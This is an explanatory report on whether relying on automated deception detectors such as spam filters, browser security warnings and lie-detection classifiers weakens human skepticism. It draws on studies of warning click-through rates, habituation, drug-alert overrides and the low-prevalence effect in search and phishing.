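# Does Delegating Deception Detection to AI Erode Human Skepticism at Population Scale?

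## What is handed to the machine, and what would count as erosion?

Automated deception detection is the use of software to judge whether a message, website, statement or action is deceptive. Mail providers filter out spam and phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted sender to steal money or passwords). Browsers warn about dangerous sites, social media platforms attach fact-checks to posts, and people ask chatbots whether a claim is true. Researchers have also trained language models to sort written statements into truths and lies. In this report, "detector" means any of these systems. One worry is that people who rely on detectors may lose the ability to judge for themselves, or just the inclination. Another is that when millions of people rely on a few similar detectors, one mistake may reach all of them at once.

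A woman receives an email about an undelivered parcel that asks for a small customs fee, and she pays it. No filter stopped the email, but she cannot tell whether the filter scored it as harmless or as just short of suspicious, and she never saw the similar emails it removed that week. She may have been unable to tell a fake notice from a real one. Or she may have been able to, but did not look or assumed that the email had passed a check because it was delivered. These are different failures, and the filter would have caused only some of them.

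### Four forms of delegation

Detectors differ in how much they leave for the person to do. A silent filter leaves the least, because it removes suspect items before anyone sees them. The person makes no decision about those items and usually does not know they existed, but must judge whatever gets through without the filter's help.

When a user can override a warning, such as the full-page alert a browser shows before opening a suspect site, her only decision is whether to continue. She knows that a detector flagged the site, but she has to decide before seeing much of it.

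A label appears beside the content without hiding it, so the person can read both and weigh one against the other. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *When an AI Says It Is False* that platforms are deploying automated fact-checkers in this role to cope with the volume of misinformation.

A verdict on request leaves the most to the person, because nothing happens until they ask. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) compared this form with an unrequested verdict. Their 2,040 judges each read one short statement about a stranger's weekend plans and decided whether it was true. One group received a classifier's prediction automatically, while another had to ask for it and pay five pence. Someone who has to ask must already have some doubt, so this form of delegation depends on the readiness to doubt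 that a detector might weaken.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for doubt

In everyday use, "being skeptical" combines two things that signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty, treats separately. The theory starts from the hit rate, which is the share of deceptive items a judge flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of honest items the judge wrongly flags. The classifier in the weekend-plans experiment had a hit rate of 81% and a false alarm rate of 47%. What those rates mean for a user depends on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are deceptive.

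The table applies the classifier's rates to 100 messages, first with half of them deceptive, as in the experiment, and then with a tenth. The last row gives results for the unaided judges from the same study, calculated from their published accuracy and accusation rates.

| Judge and base rate | Deceptive, flagged | Deceptive, missed | Honest, flagged | Honest, passed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
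| Classifier, 50 of 100 deceptive | 40 | 10 | 24 | 26 | 40 of 64 |
| Classifier, 10 of 100 deceptive | 8 | 2 | 42 | 48 | 8 of 50 |
| Unaided people, 50 of 100 deceptive | 8 | 42 | 11 | 39 | 8 of 19 |

The classifier is the same in the first two rows, but its flags are mostly right in the first and mostly wrong in the second. The absence of a flag becomes more reliable, since 10 in 36 unflagged messages are deceptive at the high base rate and only 2 in 50 at the low one. A user who learns from experience could therefore come to ignore the flags and trust unflagged messages, and on average she would have reason to.

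Discernment is the ability to tell deceptive items from honest ones. The usual measure is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, along a normal curve. A judge who flags lies and truths at the same rate has a d′ of zero, however many items she flags. The classifier's d′ is about 0.94, while the unaided judges' d′ is slightly below zero, effectively at chance.

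Skepticism is the judge's threshold for how suspicious an item has to look before they doubt it, and it can change a lot without any change in discernment. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) gives an example from Criterion-Based Content Analysis, in which a trained rater scores a statement for features such as unexpected complications or admitted gaps in memory. On an optimistic estimate of the method's power, a rater who wants to catch 95% of lies must also label 75% of true statements as lies. A rater who will mislabel only 1% of true statements catches fewer than 9% of lies. Both settings give a d′ of roughly 1, so the two raters are about equally skilled, although the first is far more skeptical.

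Making people more suspicious mostly lowers their threshold for calling something a lie. In the experiments reviewed in Levine's *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), suspicious people catch more lies but misjudge more truths, and the gains and losses average out. However, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues found in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (2020) that distrustful participants rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, which would mean that distrust makes people worse at telling the two apart. Levine doubts this because the cues people wrongly rely on, such as averted eyes, carry almost no information about whether someone is lying. Relying on them should pull accuracy toward chance, not far below it, unless the few speakers in the study were unusual. Levine's interpretation looks safer because many earlier results support it.

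A fall in skepticism is therefore not necessarily a loss. Someone who believes every statement judges 50 out of 100 correctly in a laboratory where half are lies, and 90 out of 100 where a tenth are lies. Whether believing everything leaves her better off depends on how much the ten lies harm her.

### How well people detect lies unaided

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged, without special aids or training, whether strangers were lying. The judges averaged 54% correct, where coin-flipping would give 50%. They recognized 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies, and their mean d′ was 0.24, about a quarter of the classifier's. Fewer than one in seven groups averaged above 60% correct. Groups that caught more of the lies tended to misjudge more of the truths, so the studies differed mostly in the judges' threshold for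 calling a statement a lie and little in their ability to tell lies from truths.

Even 54% may overstate how well people detect lies in everyday life, because the experimenters had asked participants to judge whether statements were true. The communication researcher Timothy Levine has built truth-default theory around this point. According to the theory, people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and without a trigger they don't even consider that a statement might be false. His favorite example is the research confederate, an assistant who poses as a fellow participant. Real participants almost never suspect the confederate, so their accuracy at detecting that lie is close to zero. Levine does not consider the default a defect, because most people are honest most of the time and communication could hardly function if listeners checked every sentence.

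*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) lists a suspected hidden motive, an inconsistency, and a warning from a third party among the triggers. A detector's flag is a third-party warning, so it can act as a trigger, and when no flag appears, the default stays in place. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies the theory to AI and algorithmic fact-checking in similar terms. If Levine is right, people were never constantly watchful, so a detector cannot displace constant watchfulness. It might displace their response to triggers they would otherwise have noticed themselves, such as a misspelled sender address.

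The low baseline also limits how much skill there is to lose. A person who starts four percentage points above chance can fall by only about four points before she is guessing, and a study would need a great many participants to detect the drop. But this baseline comes from a task in which Bond and DePaulo's typical judge watched a stranger speak for less than a minute, with no background knowledge and nothing to look up. Outside the laboratory, people can check what they are told. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, advises interviewers to ignore how a speaker comes across, gather evidence first, and test each detail against what they know. Similarly, the recipient of the parcel email can look up the shipment on the courier's own website. If detectors erode anything sizable, it is more likely to be this habit of checking than the ability to tell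 from someone's manner that they are lying.

Some trained methods are more accurate, at around 70%. Loconte and colleagues list content analysis by trained raters, interviews that withhold evidence or make lying more mentally demanding, and a simple rule of judging only how detailed a statement is. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, synthesized 144 samples of liars and truth-tellers and found that statistical combinations of behavioral cues predicted deception with nearly 70% accuracy. Unaided observers don't use most of the information in these cues.

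The easiest way to recover some accuracy is to judge a statement only by how detailed it is. In nine studies reported in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023), people who judged freely performed at chance, while people who rated only the amount of detail reached about 59% to 67% accuracy in most of the tests that yielded a percentage. Four interviewers who applied the rule live to 44 people were right 79% of the time. The rule does not work in every setting. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, an instruction to look for detail cut the share of observers who caught a deceptive interviewee from 43% to 23%. *I Told You So!* links knowledge of valid verbal cues to better recognition of truths but not of lies.

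Brennen and Magnussen are skeptical of the 70% figure. Some of the evidence for content analysis is based on the best statistical separation of true and false statements rather than on the accuracy of human raters, and correcting for this lowers the figure to around 58%. Trained judges also see many statements in a row and can adjust to that particular set, which nobody can do with a single suspicious message. The methods are slow too, because raters must score transcripts by hand and strategic interviewing takes a conversation, so hardly anyone applies them to an inbox. The people with the most lie-detection skill to lose are therefore a small group of trained specialists, who beat chance by somewhere between 8 and 20 points.

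### Four meanings of "erosion"

Erosion, in its plainest sense, is the loss of a person's skill at telling deception from honesty. Testing people without the detector, before and after a period of using it, would show such a loss. The test has to include honest items as well as deceptive ones, because someone who has only become more suspicious will catch more lies without getting better at telling the two apart. It also needs a comparison group that doesn't use the detector, since scores can change as people get practice with the test or tire of it. Researchers at MIT followed people for four weeks to look for a loss of this kind.

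When vigilance falls, a person can still tell the fake notice from the real one if she looks, but she looks less often or needs a stronger trigger to do so. An ordinary quiz will miss this because asking "is this message deceptive?" prompts her to look. Researchers can better measure vigilance by inserting known deceptive items into people's normal work without warning and counting how many they report or refuse. Organizations that send their staff simulated phishing emails already do this, but they learn about erosion only if they can compare staff who have different degrees of protection.

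A third possibility is misplaced trust in the detector. The person's own skill and general wariness may be intact, but she believes the detector is more accurate than it is. Counting how often people follow a wrong verdict does not by itself establish misplaced trust. A judge who performs at chance and always follows a classifier that is right 67% of the time will be wrong on a third of the items, but she will still do better than she would alone. Trust is misplaced when it fails to track the detector's accuracy, or when it overrides evidence the person had in front of her. The informative experiments therefore vary the detector's accuracy and measure whether reliance changes with it. Loconte and colleagues gave some participants a model that was 54% accurate and others one that was 89% accurate. Researchers can also ask people to estimate the detector's error rate and compare their answers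 with the real one. Misplaced trust ought to be the easiest kind of erosion to reverse, since accurate information about the detector might be enough.

The last meaning of erosion is a skill never acquired. Someone whose first email account came with a good filter may never have seen enough scams to learn what they look like. A before-and-after test can't detect this, because the person never had the skill to lose. Researchers would have to compare newcomers who learn with a detector to newcomers who learn without one, on the same unassisted test after the same amount of experience. Silent filtering is the form of delegation most likely to cause this, because it hides the scams people would learn from. It is less certain how much learning it prevents, because many people who are fooled never find out and so learn little from the experience, with or without a filter. The psychologist Paul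 Ekman, whose explanations Bond and DePaulo summarize, counted inadequate feedback among the reasons people fail to spot lies.

All four measurements concern individuals, and a randomized trial can in principle settle each of them. A claim about a whole population also requires repeated measurements on representative samples over years, and some way to separate the effect of detectors from everything else that changed in those years, including the deceptions themselves. It requires a count of the harm too, because total harm can fall even as individual skill declines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person receives 100 scam emails a year and falls for half of them. A filter then blocks 90, and she grows so careless that she falls for 7 of the remaining 10. She now catches 30% of the scams she sees instead of 50%, but she falls for 7 a year instead of 50. If the filter then fails for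 a whole year and she remains as careless, she falls for 70.

Population effects can arise even if no individual's judgment erodes. If everyone relies on the same filter, their errors can coincide (a correlated failure). Even careful tests of individuals would not detect this, so the evidence has to come from checking whether the detectors miss the same items.

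## Do people heed security warnings, and why do they stop?

Browser warnings are the best-documented case of delegated deception detection, because browser makers can count how people respond to them and have done so for tens of millions of real decisions. Most people heed most kinds of warning, although in 2013 Chrome users clicked past one common kind 70% of the time. Compliance, meaning doing what a warning advises, falls when the same warnings keep appearing. Researchers call this warning fatigue, but the term covers at least three causes, which need different remedies.

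### What the warnings are about

Chrome and Firefox check pages against a list from Google's Safe Browsing service, which scans the web for sites that infect visitors' computers or try to trick them. When a page matches, the browser fills the window with a malware or phishing warning that the user can dismiss. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, treat false alarms from this list as negligible, so ideally nobody would click through the warning.

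SSL warnings concern the connection to a site rather than the site itself. SSL, since replaced by TLS, is the encryption behind web addresses that begin with "https". When a browser connects, the server presents a certificate, a digital document in which a recognized certificate authority vouches for the server's identity. If the certificate fails the browser's checks, someone on the network, such as the operator of a rogue Wi-Fi hotspot, may be impersonating the site to read or alter the traffic.

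Often, though, there is no attacker. An administrator may have let the certificate expire or made one that no authority has signed, or a café's Wi-Fi login page may have interrupted the connection. The browser usually can't tell such mistakes from an attack, so it warns about both. Akhawe and Felt cite an earlier finding that a fifth of the thousand most popular SSL sites set off a false warning. (A valid certificate doesn't make a site honest either, since phishing sites can get one.)

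### From the laboratory to the field

In 2009, the evidence suggested that most people ignored security warnings. For the study *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine and colleagues asked 100 people in a laboratory to look up information online and showed them SSL warnings as they did so. On their own bank's website, 90% of participants clicked through the warnings in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, and 55% did so in Firefox 3, which had a redesigned warning. On a university library's website, the figures were 95% in Firefox 2, 100% in Internet Explorer 7 and 60% in Firefox 3.

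The laboratory setting probably caused some of this. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment and found similarly high rates, but more than 40% of their participants said the setting had influenced them. Some felt safe there, and others wanted to finish the task. An earlier experiment by Schechter and colleagues also suggests that the setting had an effect. Overall, 53% of their participants clicked through an SSL warning on a banking site, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

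Akhawe and Felt avoided the problem by using telemetry, the usage statistics that browsers send to their makers with users' consent. They recorded 25,405,944 warnings in Chrome and Firefox in the spring and early summer of 2013.

| Warning | Warnings recorded | Share clicked through |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, malware | 2,163,866 | 7.2% |
| Firefox, phishing | 100,004 | 9.1% |
| Chrome, malware | 6,040,082 | 23.2% |
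| Chrome, phishing | 386,350 | 18.0% |
| Firefox, SSL | 10,976 | 33.0% |
| Chrome, SSL | 16,704,666 | 70.2% |

Users heeded five of the six warnings most of the time, which is evidence against the idea that nobody pays attention to them. The Firefox SSL figure is the least reliable because it comes from a small number of warnings shown to people testing a pre-release version, while the other figures come from ordinary releases. People who volunteer for telemetry may also be less cautious than average, in which case users overall would heed warnings somewhat more often than these figures indicate.

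Ignorance alone does not explain why people click through warnings. Linux users, who tend to be technically skilled, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, while Windows users clicked through 8.9%, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be more willing to take risks or more confident in their computers' security.

### Chrome's SSL warning and its redesign

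Chrome users clicked through SSL warnings twice as often as Firefox users, but part of the gap comes from how the warnings were counted. Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times despite one. Her click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox (one of two warnings) and 90% in Chrome (nine of ten). Chrome also did not let users click through at all on certain important sites, such as PayPal, which removed from the count some of the warnings people would have been most likely to heed. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

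The design of the warning also affected compliance. In a later experiment, Google briefly showed Chrome users a version of Firefox's warning, and compliance rose from about 30% to 44%. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) then set out to write a better warning, one that users would understand or, failing that, comply with. They wanted users to know that the threat comes from someone on the network, that it puts at risk the data held on that particular website, and that a false alarm is less likely on a well-run site such as a bank's.

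They replaced the technical wording with a single short sentence under the heading "Your connection is not private", and compared the text with the warnings of four existing browsers in 7,537 one-question surveys. One question asked whether a person who ignored the warning while checking email risked a hacker reading the email (correct) or the computer getting malware. With the new text 49.2% answered correctly, up from 37.7% with Chrome's old text, but still about what guessing would produce. When asked what a hacker could see if they ignored the warning on a bank's website, 65% chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer, and 18% chose bank statements. Respondents did better on false alarms. They rated an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a movie site, but they did so with every browser's text, so this result can't be attributed to the new wording.

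The redesign also changed the warning's appearance. The safe choice became a bright blue button, and the link for proceeding moved behind the word "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this "opinionated design". They tested text and appearance separately on users of pre-release versions of Chrome:

| Text | Appearance | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% |
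| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

People understood the warning's new text slightly better, but it barely changed what they did, whereas the new appearance raised compliance by 26 percentage points. Google released the gray version to everyone in August 2014, and it led millions of people a month to turn back without getting them to understand why. Compliance rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later.

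### When people trust the site more than the warning

Chrome's malware warning was nearly always right, but people still ignored it, and the daily click-through rate ranged from 10% to 27% in October 2013. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues (2014), in *Your Reputation Precedes You*, suspected that users didn't believe warnings about sites they knew. They analyzed nearly 3.9 million malware warnings from four weeks in early 2014 and found that users clicked through 25.4% of warnings about sites already in their browsing history, compared with 13.1% for other sites.

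The click-through rate for new sites stayed between about 9% and 17% from day to day, while the rate for familiar sites ranged from 16% to 54%. The share of a day's warnings that concerned familiar sites did not predict that day's click-through rate, so familiarity does not explain the swings. News may be one factor. In February 2013, a compromised advertising network set off warnings on YouTube and ABC News, and some news outlets advised people to heed them. The click-through rate dropped from 15% to 8%, even though the sites were very familiar.

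To find out what people were thinking, the researchers also surveyed 1,386 online workers about hypothetical warnings. In the basic version of the survey, 37% said they would proceed to YouTube despite a malware warning, but only 3% said they would proceed to an unknown blog. One wrote that YouTube was so well known that the block must be an error. When participants could explore the warning's other pages before deciding, some looked for details about the problem, and several said they would search the news or social media for other reports of it.

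These people checked the detector against what they already knew, which is roughly what a skeptical user should do. But they did not realize that attackers can compromise a reputable site for a few hours, so they gave too much weight to years of safe visits. Urging them to be more skeptical in general would not obviously help, because they were already skeptical of the warning.

### Three causes of warning fatigue

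Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal, and it occurs whether or not the signal is right. The brain compares a signal with its memory of earlier ones and gives it less attention if they match. In an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, participants saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession. When its text changed, only 14% noticed immediately.

In the cry-wolf effect, people learn that a warning is usually wrong and trust it less, even if they still read every word. Unlike habituation, this is a reasonable inference from experience. It can arise even with a decent detector, because most flags are false when deception is rare, as the first table in this report shows. But people can extend this inference too far. Felt and colleagues worried that people who confuse SSL warnings with malware warnings would carry their distrust of SSL warnings over to malware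 warnings, which deserve much more trust.

The third cause is the effort it takes to follow security advice. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users who reject the advice are making an economically rational choice, because the total effort is worth far more than the direct losses it would prevent. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss across all users is about one second per day. A precaution that takes each user longer than that wastes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

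Herley's argument is stronger against a daily chore, such as inspecting every web address, than against a warning that appears once a month. Everyone spends time on the chore, but few people would ever have been victims. The monthly warning takes much less time, although heeding it can still be a real sacrifice if it means giving up a page the user needs. The argument also relies on averages. A loss that averages one second a day per user may be ruinous for the person who suffers it, and she might sensibly give up more than the average loss to avoid it, as people do when they buy insurance.

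Field data rarely separate the three causes. Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users clicked through the most common SSL error, an unrecognized certificate issuer, 81.8% of the time, and through expired certificates, which were about a third as common, 57.4% of the time. Half of the clicks came within about 1.7 seconds for the common error and 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as fatigue. Habituation would produce the same pattern, and so would the cry-wolf effect if people had seen the common error many times without coming to harm. Akhawe and Felt also suggest that regular visitors expect the unrecognized-issuer warning because it appears on every visit to a site, while an expired certificate surprises them on a site that used to work.

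The redesign of Chrome's SSL warning raised compliance by 25 points without making the warnings more accurate, so false alarms cannot have made the old level inevitable. It is unclear which cause of low compliance the redesign overcame, because a new look interrupts habituation, while a prominent "safe" button and a hidden "proceed" link change the effort each choice takes. Novelty alone seems unlikely to explain the increase, because the effect lasted for months.

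### Five days in a scanner and three weeks on a phone

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) examines habituation most closely. Most earlier studies showed people many warnings in a single session, so they revealed little about how habituation develops over days or whether a night's rest reverses it. Vance and colleagues ran one experiment to measure attention over a working week and another to measure behavior over three weeks.

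In the first experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for half an hour on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 260 images of warnings and ordinary software, for three seconds each, and rated how severe the warnings were. Twenty warnings always looked the same. Another twenty were "polymorphic", meaning that their appearance changed between showings. They could gain a warning symbol or a red background, or they could jiggle or zoom. Each warning appeared four times a day. Some of the software pictures were new each day, so that the researchers could tell habituation apart from tiredness.

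With each repetition, activity fell in brain regions that process visual information, and people's eyes fixated on fewer points. The average number of fixations per image dropped from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. It fell more slowly for the changing warnings. The researchers had also expected attention to the changing warnings to recover more overnight, but neither the brain scans nor the eye tracking supported that.

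People may look at a warning less and still obey it, so the second experiment recorded what they did. The participants were 102 students, who used their own phones and believed the study was about how people rank apps. Every weekday for three weeks, they visited an app store that the researchers had secretly built and chose three of ten apps to install and review. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Four of the possible permissions were plainly unacceptable, such as recording from the microphone at any time or charging purchases to the user's credit card. The researchers told students not to install apps that requested these, tested them on the rule before they started, and warned that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many such apps.

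At first, students in both groups rejected 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%.

The researchers' statistical model shows how such a decline builds up. It predicts the odds of rejecting a risky app, that is, the chance of rejecting it divided by the chance of installing it. For unchanging warnings, the odds start at about 8 to 1 and shrink by 2.7% with every warning a student sees. One warning makes almost no difference. Students saw about 71 on average, though, and

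8 × 0.973⁷¹ ≈ 1.15

which corresponds to rejecting about 54% of risky apps, close to what the students did. For changing warnings the odds shrink by only 1.2% each time. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of rejection, although that estimate is imprecise.

Habituation probably wasn't the only reason compliance fell. The apps were harmless, so a student who broke the rule and suffered no consequences could have learned that the warnings didn't signal real danger. Rejecting an app also meant finding another, which is the kind of effort Herley has in mind. But neither explanation accounts for the gap between the groups, because changing a warning's color or animation doesn't make it more accurate or easier to obey. Compliance fell by 32 points with unchanging warnings and by 11 with changing ones. The 21-point difference is a fair estimate of how much compliance the changing design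 preserved by holding attention, and the remaining 11 points could come from any of the three causes.

The students still knew which permissions were dangerous. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, and about the harmless ones at 2.0. So they seem to have become less vigilant without losing that knowledge, although the survey named each permission, which prompted them to think about it.

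### Doctors and drug alerts

Hospitals have a similar problem, even though the people who see the warnings are better trained and have more at stake. When a doctor enters a prescription, software checks it against the patient's record and shows an alert for problems such as an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. The doctor can override the alert and prescribe anyway. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a research review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

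Whether people should heed warnings is less clear. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined about 157,000 alerts, of which clinicians had overridden 53%. Reviewers judged a sample of the overrides against clinical criteria and found about half appropriate. Clinicians overrode similar shares of allergy alerts (77%) and kidney-function alerts (78%), but the reviewers approved of 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney ones. For allergies, the fault lay mostly with the alerts, while for kidney function it lay mostly with the clinicians' response. The override rates alone would not have shown this difference.

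### Making warnings rare

If people stop heeding warnings because they see them repeatedly, the obvious remedy is to show fewer. Akhawe and Felt recommended this in 2013, and Google has since designed a warning based on the idea for sites that still use plain HTTP. HTTP has no encryption, so an attacker on the network can read or alter the traffic. Chrome used to label such pages "Not Secure" in the address bar, but that label is easy to overlook and appears only after the connection has exposed the user's data.

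Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, announced that Chrome would ask permission before connecting to a site without HTTPS. By then more than 95% of page visits on most systems used HTTPS, but warning about all the others would still have interrupted about one visit in fifty. The team therefore exempted private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, and set Chrome not to warn repeatedly about sites a person visits regularly. They also asked the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic to switch. In a trial on a small share of users, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% saw fewer than three.

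The warning rolled out on schedule, in April 2026 to the more than one billion users who had opted into extra protection and in October to everyone else. On October 21, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues confirmed in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that it was on by default for all users. Warnings have been even rarer than in the trial. According to early Google figures quoted by Pogorelec (2026) in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, nearly 95% of desktop users see no HTTP warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more. After a user approves a site, Chrome asks again only if they haven't visited it for at least two weeks.

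Browser warnings may be rare enough to hold people's attention. The students in the app-store experiment saw nearly five permission warnings a day, but Felt and colleagues estimated in 2015 that most Chrome users saw one SSL warning a month or fewer, and compliance with the redesigned warning barely changed over several months. The steep decline in the app-store experiment may therefore be a poor guide to how people respond to browser warnings today, although it remains relevant to anyone who handles alerts all day, including people who review alerts about AI systems.

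Making warnings rarer does less to prevent the cry-wolf effect. An HTTP warning is accurate in that the connection is insecure, but most such visits presumably involve no attacker, so a user who proceeds will notice nothing wrong. Although she sees fewer warnings, each one can still lead her to conclude that they don't matter.

Chrome users may soon see another batch of warnings when there is no attacker. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), from March 15, 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate depends on an authority using a type of key called ECDSA P-256. Google is phasing out these keys as it moves to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Site owners have until then to replace their certificates. An unknown number will forget, and their visitors will see a warning even though nothing about the site has changed.

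Kovacs (2026), in *Google Hardens Chrome Against ClickFix Attacks, Insecure HTTP Connections*, reports that Google has added new site warnings and analysis by its Gemini AI models to Chrome's scam defenses. A list of known bad sites produces very few false alarms. If AI analysis produces more, users may have to relearn how far to trust a warning.

### Compliance and discernment

Nearly all of the browser research measures compliance, meaning whether people turn back when a warning appears. It usually can't show whether they turn back from the right sites. Felt and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which of their SSL warnings came from real attacks, so they could not calculate whether people complied more or less often during an attack.

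Compliance rates alone don't measure how well users tell real attacks from false alarms. In an invented example, Chrome displays 10,000 SSL warnings, 100 of them during real attacks, and users can't tell which are which. At the old compliance rate of 37%, they escape 37 attacks and abandon 3,663 honest sites. At the new rate of 62%, they escape 62 attacks and abandon 6,138 honest sites. The redesign has made them safer, but their discernment is zero at both rates. Now suppose users could partly tell the difference, and escaped 95 attacks while abandoning 6,105 honest sites. Their compliance rate would also be 62%, but their d′ would be about 1.3, better than that of the lie-detection classifier described earlier.

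For the same reason, a fall in compliance is weak evidence that people have become more gullible. Someone who dismisses a phishing warning may be too trusting of the site, too skeptical of the detector, or just in a hurry. A rise in compliance may mean only that people now leave the judgment to the browser. Only a test with the warnings switched off could show whether they can still recognize a fake site.

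A small experiment by Egelman and colleagues, which Akhawe and Felt summarize, comes closer to that test than the telemetry does. Sixty people who thought they were in a shopping study checked their email and found fake order confirmations among the real ones. Those who clicked a link in a fake saw a phishing warning. None of those who saw Firefox's full warning gave the fake site their details, while 90% of those who saw one of Internet Explorer's warnings, which was easy to miss, did. These people had already failed to spot the fake email, and few of them caught the mistake without a warning that forced them to stop.

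## What happens to human vigilance when filters remove most of the deception?

A browser warning interrupts people at the moment of danger, but an email filter gives them no prompt. They may notice only that nearly all of their email is honest. Psychologists have long known that people searching for something rare miss a larger share of it than people searching for something common, which they call the prevalence effect. If this applies to email, people with a better filter will be worse at catching the deceptive messages that still reach them. The total number of messages that succeed also depends on how many get past the filter.

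### Rare targets in X-rays and luggage

The question first came up in radiology. In North America, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In a typical laboratory search task, half of the images contain a target. Older research on vigilance had suggested that people overlook rare signals, but those signals appeared only briefly, while an X-ray stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on.

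In the experiment that made the effect widely known, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training does not seem to protect people. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists and airport screeners among those affected, as well as drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

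People also search differently when targets are rare. In the baggage-screening research reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they looked at fewer objects in each image and decided sooner that no target was there. They missed more targets but raised fewer false alarms.

### A higher threshold or weaker discernment?

When hits and false alarms both fall, people have probably raised their threshold for doubt while their discernment stayed the same. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, tested this by pooling 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1% to 30% of displays held a target with one in which about half did. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was 1.8 standard deviations higher, a very large effect. Their discernment was 0.13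 standard deviations lower, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Individual experiments sometimes find a loss of discernment, and *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* describes one, but that loss was tiny compared with the shift in threshold.

The figure of 1.8 is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also left out more than half of the eligible comparisons for lack of data. Still, the results are consistent enough that they expect almost any new study of this kind to find a shift in the same direction.

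People's threshold for reporting a target can come back down. In some of Wolfe's experiments, people who had lost vigilance but not skill became more willing to report targets after a short burst of frequent targets with feedback on each answer. They stayed more willing when targets became rare again.

Whether the effect carries over to email also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose by nearly one standard deviation more in studies that told people after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was no target, which teaches people not to expect one. Without feedback, the opposite can happen. Levari and colleagues found that people sorting items one at a time broadened a category as its members became rare. When threatening faces became rare, for example, people started to see neutral faces as threatening.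 A person with a good spam filter might likewise start to suspect harmless newsletters.

Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019), researchers at the US standards agency NIST, noted in *A Phish Scale* that these two lines of research make opposite predictions about phishing and hoped that further work would reconcile them. Feedback explains much of the difference but does not settle which prediction fits email. Nobody grades a person's inbox decisions, but later events often confirm that an email was honest, as when the meeting takes place or the parcel arrives. This feedback should raise the threshold, although it comes late and not for every message. My best guess from the laboratory work is that the prevalence effect is real in email but weaker than in the search experiments.

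### Experiments with rare phishing emails

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested for the effect in email. Their participants did simulated clerical work that involved 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell along a roughly logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer, so going from 2% to 1% would lower accuracy by about as many percentage points as going from 20% to 10%.

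Sawyer and Hancock concluded that teams of people and machines face a "prevalence paradox", in which the person becomes more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automation removes more of them. They also suggested that an attacker could exploit this by keeping attacks rare.

The experiment had only 33 participants, all students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019), a blog post from a company that sells security software and training. If they were divided evenly, 11 people saw three attacks each at the 1% rate, so the key result comes from about 33 decisions. Sawyer and Hancock varied the rate of attacks, not the quality of a filter, so extending the result from rare attacks to better automation is an inference.

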